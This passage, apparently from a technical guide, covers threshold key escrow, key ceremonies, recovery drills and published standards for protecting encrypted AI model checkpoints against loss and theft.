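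Under the same assumptions, the 3-of-3 scheme behind the failed election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), described earlier, has a one-in-seven chance of failing. Moving to 2-of-3 for the rerun cuts the chance of loss by a factor of 20 but raises the chance of theft by a factor of about 150. It also allows two colluding trustees to recover the key. Adding two trustees and using a 3-of-5 split would have prevented that while tolerating two lost shares. When losing one share would make the key unrecoverable, adding holders is usually better than lowering the quorum.

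### When shares are lost or stolen together

The figures in the table assume that every loss and every theft is independent. A single event that affects several shares can matter more than everything else. If $c$ is the chance of an event that takes out enough shares to lose the key, then

$$P(\text{loss}) = c + (1-c)\,P_{\text{independent}}$$

The same formula applies to theft. The result is at least $c$ for any $k$ and $n$, so the team has to reduce $c$ itself.

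#### Shared buildings

Suppose the team keeps three of its five shares in one headquarters building, which has a 1% chance of burning down. The chance of losing the key rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A burglar who gets into the building's safe could also steal enough shares to reconstruct the key.

If a fire destroys a building that holds two of the five shares, the team needs all three that remain. The risk of losing the key is then 14.3%, the same as with a 3-of-3 split, until someone creates new shares. The possibility of such a fire adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the overall chance of loss. In a 3-of-5 scheme, no building should therefore hold more than two shares. The same limit should probably apply to cities and regions, because damage from the Gulf strikes in Bahrain spread across zones that were supposed to fail separately.

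#### Staff turnover

People lose key shares when they change jobs, forget combinations or throw out old envelopes, and nobody notices until the shares are needed. If each share has a 5% chance of loss per year and the team never checks, each has a 14.3% chance of being gone after three years, and the chance of losing a 3-of-5 key is 2.3%. If the team checks every year and replaces missing shares, the chance of losing the key over three years falls to about 0.35%.

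Replacing a share normally requires a quorum to recover the key and split it again with new random coefficients. Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the key because they lie on different curves. But three old shares can still recover it, so the holders have to destroy the old set. If too many old shares are missing, the team should create a new recovery key and wrap its data keys with it.

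Losing several holders at once would be worse. If three work on the same team and the company closes it, they may all leave in the same week. Choosing holders from different departments and naming a deputy for each safe reduces this risk.

#### Coercion

A criminal who threatens one holder may be able to threaten three, especially if all three work in the same office. A government can order every holder in its territory to hand over a share. A 0.1% chance of successful coercion would raise the chance of theft from 0.008% to 0.108%, almost 14 times as much.

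Placing shares in several countries helps, as long as no one country has a quorum. But a court can order the company itself to recover the key, and the company may then instruct its employees to cooperate. Using an outside holder, such as a law firm or a bank in another country, makes this harder but not impossible. The team should also keep the list of holders confidential, so that an attacker must first find out whom to threaten. At least two people need to know where the list is, or it becomes another single point of failure.

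### The argument against escrow

The best-known case against escrow comes from a 1990s dispute over US government access to encrypted communications. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) that any system for recovering keys makes encryption less secure, more expensive and harder to use.

They argue that encryption is meant to leave only one way to read a message, with the user's key, and that a recovery system creates a second way, which the user doesn't control. Insiders at the recovery agent can abuse it. Because the agent holds keys for many users, it is also a much more valuable target than any one of them. Some systems erase their keys after each conversation so that nobody can decrypt it later, and a recovery system would have to keep those keys. The government's plans also required very large numbers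 of users, agents and police forces to authenticate one another correctly, on a scale that nobody had attempted.

Much of the difficulty came from government demands. Governments wanted fast access at any hour, without the user's knowledge, to live communications as well as stored files, and in products used around the world. Abelson and colleagues recognized that businesses instead need to recover their own stored data.

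A developer that escrows its own keys avoids the most demanding of these requirements:

- Nobody needs secret access. The developer can require several people to be present and alert everyone when someone opens a safe.
- An archive can usually wait a few days, so the shares can stay offline. Access within hours would require an online service, which is much easier to attack.
- There are five holders who know one another, not thousands of strangers.
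- The data consists of stored files that the developer wants to read again. It has to keep a key for them in any case.

The other premises still hold. Escrow creates a second way to read the checkpoints, and insiders can abuse it. Risk may be even more concentrated, because one offline recovery key can open every checkpoint the developer has ever saved. A separate recovery key for each year or project limits the damage.

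A KMS can record every request, but offline recovery, such as three people combining their shares on a laptop, leaves no log. Keeping each share in a numbered tamper-evident bag partly makes up for this, because a holder can't open the bag without leaving a trace.

To destroy a model by erasing its keys, a developer has to destroy the KEK in the KMS and then either delete every data key wrapped under the recovery key or destroy at least three of the five shares. Even then, it can't easily prove that nobody had made duplicates. Models that it may have to erase should have their own recovery key, or none.

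Whether the extra risk is acceptable depends on how the developer stores the recovery key. Suppose the KEK in the KMS has a 0.1% chance of loss and a 0.1% chance of theft. Adding a 3-of-5 recovery key reduces the chance of losing both ways to decrypt to about one in a million and raises the chance of theft only to 0.108%. A single full copy in one safe would raise the chance of theft to 2.1%. Abelson and colleagues' warning therefore applies fully to careless escrow, but there is a strong case for a well-separated quorum if the holders really are independent.

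### An escrow ceremony

A ceremony is a scripted procedure for creating and distributing shares in front of witnesses. The ceremony below creates an offline recovery key with a 3-of-5 split. A private key can be long, so the ceremony encrypts it with a random 256-bit sealing key and splits only the sealing key.

1. **Choose the holders and places.** Check that no building, department or country will have more than two shares. Name a deputy for each holder, but don't give deputies copies.
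2. **Prepare an offline computer.** It should have no wireless hardware and no disk that anyone will use again. Two people separately check the hash of the software, on different machines, before loading it.
3. **Generate the key pair.** Every witness writes down the fingerprint of the public key. The team will later build this value into the job's software.
4. **Make a test file.** Encrypt a small file with a data key, wrap that data key under the public key, and confirm that the private key opens it.
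5. **Encrypt the private key.** The computer generates the sealing key, encrypts the private key with it and writes several copies of the encrypted result to separate media. It then erases the readable private key.
6. **Split the sealing key.** The computer prints one share per card, with its number, the quorum, the date, the public key's fingerprint and a checksum (a few extra characters that reveal typing errors). The printer should have no memory, or the team should destroy it afterwards.
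7. **Check each card.** The computer erases the sealing key and all the shares. Each holder then types in the share from the card, out of sight of the others, and the computer tests the checksum. This catches smudges, missing characters and cards in the wrong hands.
8. **Check that the shares work together.** Recover the sealing key from shares 1, 2 and 3, then from 1, 2 and 4, and then from 1, 2 and 5. Each time, use it to decrypt the private key and open the test file.
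9. **Seal the cards.** Each holder puts the card in an opaque, numbered, tamper-evident bag with a copy of the encrypted private key. A witness records the bag's number and who has it.
10. **Destroy what is left.** Erase the computer's memory by cutting the power, then destroy its storage. Only the public key, the test file and the signed record leave the room by any other route.
11. **Deliver the bags.** The holders travel separately. Each one reports the bag number and the condition of the seal after locking the bag away, and a second person confirms that the deputy can get into the safe.
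12. **Start using the public key.** The job begins wrapping data keys under it only after all five bags have arrived. If one goes missing on the way, the team destroys the other four and repeats the ceremony, which costs a day but no checkpoints.

Step 8 tests only three of the ten possible groups of three shares, but this is enough to verify all ten. Shares 1 and 2, together with the correct sealing key, determine a single parabola. If shares 3, 4 and 5 each give the correct key when combined with shares 1 and 2, they all lie on that parabola, so any three of the five shares will recover the key.

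The holders should inspect their seals every year and whenever one of them leaves. If a seal is broken, the team should assume that someone has copied the share. One exposed share isn't enough to open anything, and a new split makes it useless if the holders destroy the other four old cards, because a thief then can't collect the two others needed from that set.

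## Rehearse recovery and judge whether it works

The team needs a drill to confirm that it can recover a checkpoint with the card in a sealed bag, because an unbroken seal shows only that nobody has opened the bag. If a recovery has eight steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working at the first attempt, the chance that all eight do so is $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

### A full drill

The drill takes place in a new cloud account that shares no logins or keys with production. The team treats the production KMS and identity system as destroyed. Both are still running, so a firewall should block the drill's machines from reaching them. Otherwise the recovery could rely on one of them without anyone noticing. The people who designed the procedure should watch without helping, because they may be unavailable in a real disaster.

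1. The leader starts a clock. The team signs in with the emergency login and opens the dependency record.
2. The leader calls the holders, and three of the five bring their cards to an offline computer.
3. The computer combines the shares and decrypts the recovery key, which serves as the KEK. The team compares the fingerprint of its public key with the record.
4. The computer unwraps the checkpoint's data key and wraps it again under the public key of a new KEK in the clean account. Only this new wrapped copy leaves the room.
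5. The job has the new KEK unwrap the data key, then decrypts the checkpoint files.
6. A program compares the hash of each file with the record.
7. The job loads the checkpoint onto GPUs.
8. The job resumes training for a few steps. The team compares the loss, a measure of the model's error, with the values that the original run logged just after saving.

The last step can reveal faults that comparing hashes can miss. Matching hashes prove that the files haven't changed since the save, but the save may have been incomplete. For example, the job may start without its optimizer state, and the loss may then jump. Small differences in loss are normal when the number of GPUs has changed, because that changes how the numbers round. For an archive that contains only weights, the team can run a fixed set of prompts and compare the outputs.

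| Step | What success proves | What a canary decryption tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | The emergency login and instructions work without production systems | Nothing, because it uses a production login |
| Assemble the quorum | Enough holders answer, open their safes and find their cards | Nothing |
| Restore the KEK | The cards are readable and the recovery software still runs | Only the KEK in the production KMS |
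| Unwrap the data key | The backup site has the right wrapped key | Only the canary's own wrapped key |
| Decrypt the files | The team has the right software and settings | Only a small file |
| Check the hashes | The files are complete and unchanged | Only that small file |
| Load the checkpoint | The model code and the available GPUs can use the files | Nothing |
| Resume training | The optimizer state and the position in the training data survived | Nothing |

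A daily canary is still necessary, since it can reveal a disabled KEK months before the next drill.

### How long recovery takes

The table below compares an offline recovery key, split among five holders, with a second KEK in another cloud account. Reading a 14 TB checkpoint at 10 GB per second takes about 23 minutes. The other times are assumptions, which a team should replace with measurements from its own drill.

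| Step | Offline recovery key | Second KEK in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to recover and reach people | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Bring three holders and their cards together | 24 hours | Not needed |
| Prepare hardware and restore the KEK, or restore permission to use it | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Unwrap the data key | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Read and decrypt the files | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
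| Restart the job | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | About 30.5 hours | About 3 hours |

When recovery uses the offline key, gathering people takes 85% of the recovery time and reading the files takes 1.3%. Halving the travel time would save 12 hours, while doubling the storage speed would save 12 minutes. Having more holders than the quorum requires also helps. If each holder has an 80% chance of arriving within a day, the chance of assembling a quorum of three in that time is 94% with five holders but only 51% with three.

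The team can start copying the encrypted files to the clean account immediately, while it waits, because copying them requires no key. Moving 14 TB over a 10-gigabit connection takes just over three hours. The transfer adds no time to the offline recovery, but it would lengthen recovery with the second KEK from about 3 hours to about 4.5, because the other preparations take only about an hour and a half. It is better to keep a copy of the files near the backup GPUs.

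Read speed also needs testing. Lablup's job took 33 minutes on average to load a checkpoint of about 1.3 TB along with its training data. At that rate, 14 TB would take about six hours.

These delays matter most for an active run. If 16,384 GPUs sit idle for 30.5 hours, the team loses about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. With the second KEK, the loss is about $100,000. An active run therefore needs a backup KEK that is available online. The offline key suits archives and cases where the team has lost every cloud account.

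#### When security rules slow recovery

Strict protection against theft can slow recovery. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures to protect AI models from the most capable state attackers. Systems with access to the weights would operate in isolated enclaves, each in a single facility, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

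Suppose the limit on outbound data is so low that a thief would need a year to send out 2 TB of 16-bit weights. Sending a 14 TB checkpoint would then take seven years, so someone has to carry it on drives. That trip could take as long as the key holders' journey, though both can happen at the same time.

The enclaves would also run only code that the developer has tested and signed. The draft bans interactive coding inside them, so an engineer couldn't repair a faulty recovery script there. The developer would need to sign the recovery software in advance and use that exact version in the drill.

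### Running the drill safely

For a few hours, the drill creates a way to decrypt a checkpoint outside the normal KMS, without its logs and access rules. The team can limit the danger by using a checkpoint that isn't worth stealing. To make one, it can start a production-size model from random weights, train it for a few hundred steps and save it with the production software. This checkpoint is the full 14 TB and has a complete optimizer state, but the model has no useful abilities. The checkpoint still reveals the model's architecture, so the team should keep it confidential.

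The drill checkpoint needs its own recovery key, of the same type as the real one. The team can create both keys in the same ceremony and give each holder two sealed bags, one for each key. In the drill, the holders open only the bags for the drill key and inspect the seals on the others.

The real cards then remain untested. A good time to test them is when the team has to recover the real key anyway, for example to replace a departing holder's share. While that key is available, the offline computer can also unwrap the backup data keys of some archived checkpoints and compare them with stored hashes. Afterwards, the team splits the key again and the holders destroy all the old cards.

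*Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), notes from a workshop on Google's disaster exercises, lists useful rules: real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, staff label their messages clearly, and the exercise must not affect outside users. Exercises can still have odd side effects. When Google once took its source code system offline at 6 p.m., thousands of engineers had nothing to do and went to the company's cafés. In a recovery drill, blocking the drill's machines from the production KMS is safer than switching the KMS off, which could stop a training run.

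A thief could call the holders and claim to be running a drill. Before opening a safe, holders should confirm every request by calling a second person on a number they already have.

At least two witnesses who hold no shares should watch the drill. They record who was present, which bags the holders opened, and every key and copy that the team created. They stay until the team has cleaned up:

1. Erase the offline computer's memory and destroy its storage.
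2. Delete the decrypted files, disks and snapshots in the clean account.
3. Disable the temporary KEK and schedule its destruction. At AWS this takes at least seven days, so a witness should check later that it has happened.
4. Destroy the opened drill cards and split the drill key again, or create a new one.
5. Try to decrypt the checkpoint from the drill account once more. The attempt should fail.

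The team should also check whether its security staff noticed the drill. If nobody asked why someone was opening safes or copying 14 TB to a new account, a thief might be able to do the same.

### What published standards require

#### Key management guidance

NIST deals with lost keys directly. Its *Key Management Guidelines* lists Revision 5 of the *Recommendation for Key Management*, published in 2020, as the general guidance. NIST released a draft of Revision 6 in December 2025, and its publication list, *Key Management*, still showed it as a draft in April 2026. Private companies can follow this guidance voluntarily. NIST uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

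Revision 5 doesn't require every key to be recoverable, but an organization that needs to recover a key after its normal period of use must either archive the key or be able to reconstruct it. NIST requires organizations to store archived keys separately from operational data and recommends keeping copies in physically separate locations. An organization must keep a symmetric KEK at least until nobody needs to decrypt the keys it has wrapped, so destroying an old KEK while archived checkpoints still depend on it would break this rule. After a recovery, the organization must immediately erase the key from the system that used it, but keep the archived copy for as long as necessary.

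*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025, draft of Revision 6) advises archiving a symmetric KEK or keeping it offline, for example in a safe that takes two people to open. It also advises revoking a recovered symmetric key as soon as possible, so that nobody encrypts new data with it. After a real disaster, the team should therefore create a new KEK instead of putting the recovered one back into service.

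The draft requires a plan for keeping operations going and lists typical problems to prepare for, including lost key cards, broken card readers and old software that is no longer available. Barker and Barker recommend spare parts, written instructions and staff trained in their recovery tasks. Their section on contingency planning doesn't mention rehearsals. Federal key-recovery systems must ensure that a saved key is valid, which arguably requires a test, but the draft sets no schedule for this.

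#### Standards for protecting model weights

Early guidance for AI developers focused on theft. In 2024, the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 attack methods and defines five security levels, according to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

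Nevo's later *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* widens the aim, proposing a national program to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Sabotage includes an intruder destroying a KEK, but not an administrator deleting one by mistake. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to research know-how, where the concern is again unauthorized disclosure.

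The SL5 draft comes closer to covering accidental loss. Thiergart and colleagues name availability as an objective, alongside confidentiality and integrity. They also call for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models or their keys. Applying this rule to key deletion would stop many accidents as well as attacks by a single insider.

However, the draft's ten families of controls don't include contingency planning, which covers backup and recovery in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A developer could implement the whole draft without ever testing a backup key. The gap may be temporary, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. The complete standard is meant to build on existing government baselines that draw on the NIST catalog, which is meant to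 address human error and natural disasters as well as attacks.

*AAIRAF* (2026), an AI framework from the US engineering company MTSI, has a section on backing up and recovering models and data.

### What an assessor should ask for

Because a developer can meet a security standard without having rehearsed recovery, an assessor should ask for direct evidence.

| Request | Good answer | Reason to investigate |
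|---|---|---|
| Date and result of the last full drill | Within the past year, with measured times, faults found and repairs made | Only canary results, or a drill that used the production login |
| Share of archived checkpoints sampled | A random sample, plus at least one checkpoint under every KEK | Only recent checkpoints, or ones the team chose because they were convenient |
| Number of people who can delete a key alone | None | A count that leaves out programs and administrators who can change permissions |
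| Keys with no second location | None that protect an archived checkpoint | A backup in the same account or building |

A drill that finds no problems may have missed them. Google's workshop notes measure a test's success by the failures it exposes, because a good test finds a weakness before a real disaster does. If a team reports several perfect drills in a row, the assessor should check whether the same people restored the same checkpoint each time. The team should also repeat the drill after changing its KMS, its checkpoint format or several of its holders, because earlier results may no longer apply.

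#### How many checkpoints to sample

If a fraction $f$ of a large archive is unrecoverable, the chance that a random sample of $n$ checkpoints contains no bad ones is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the archived checkpoints are unrecoverable, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 59 has a chance of just under 5%. Reading 59 checkpoints of 14 TB each takes about 23 hours at 10 GB per second. If only 1% are unrecoverable, getting the chance below 5% requires a sample of 299.

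A fault in a KEK affects every checkpoint under it, so one test per KEK, or per key version at Google, is enough to reveal it. The larger random sample is for finding faults in individual checkpoints, such as a missing wrapped data key or a damaged file. These tests involve valuable models, so the team should run them through the production KMS with all its normal controls.

#### Counting people and places

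The count of logins that can delete a key should include those used by automated tools and AI agents. It should also include any login that can grant itself the permission, delete imported key material or close the account. The assessor can ask one administrator, acting alone, to try to schedule the deletion of a test KEK that is under the same rules as the real ones. The KMS should reject the request.

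The assessor should check whether there is a second location for each kind of disaster separately. An AWS replica key, for example, counts as a second location if a region is lost, but not if the account is lost. The wrapped data keys need the same check, since they may all be in one storage bucket.
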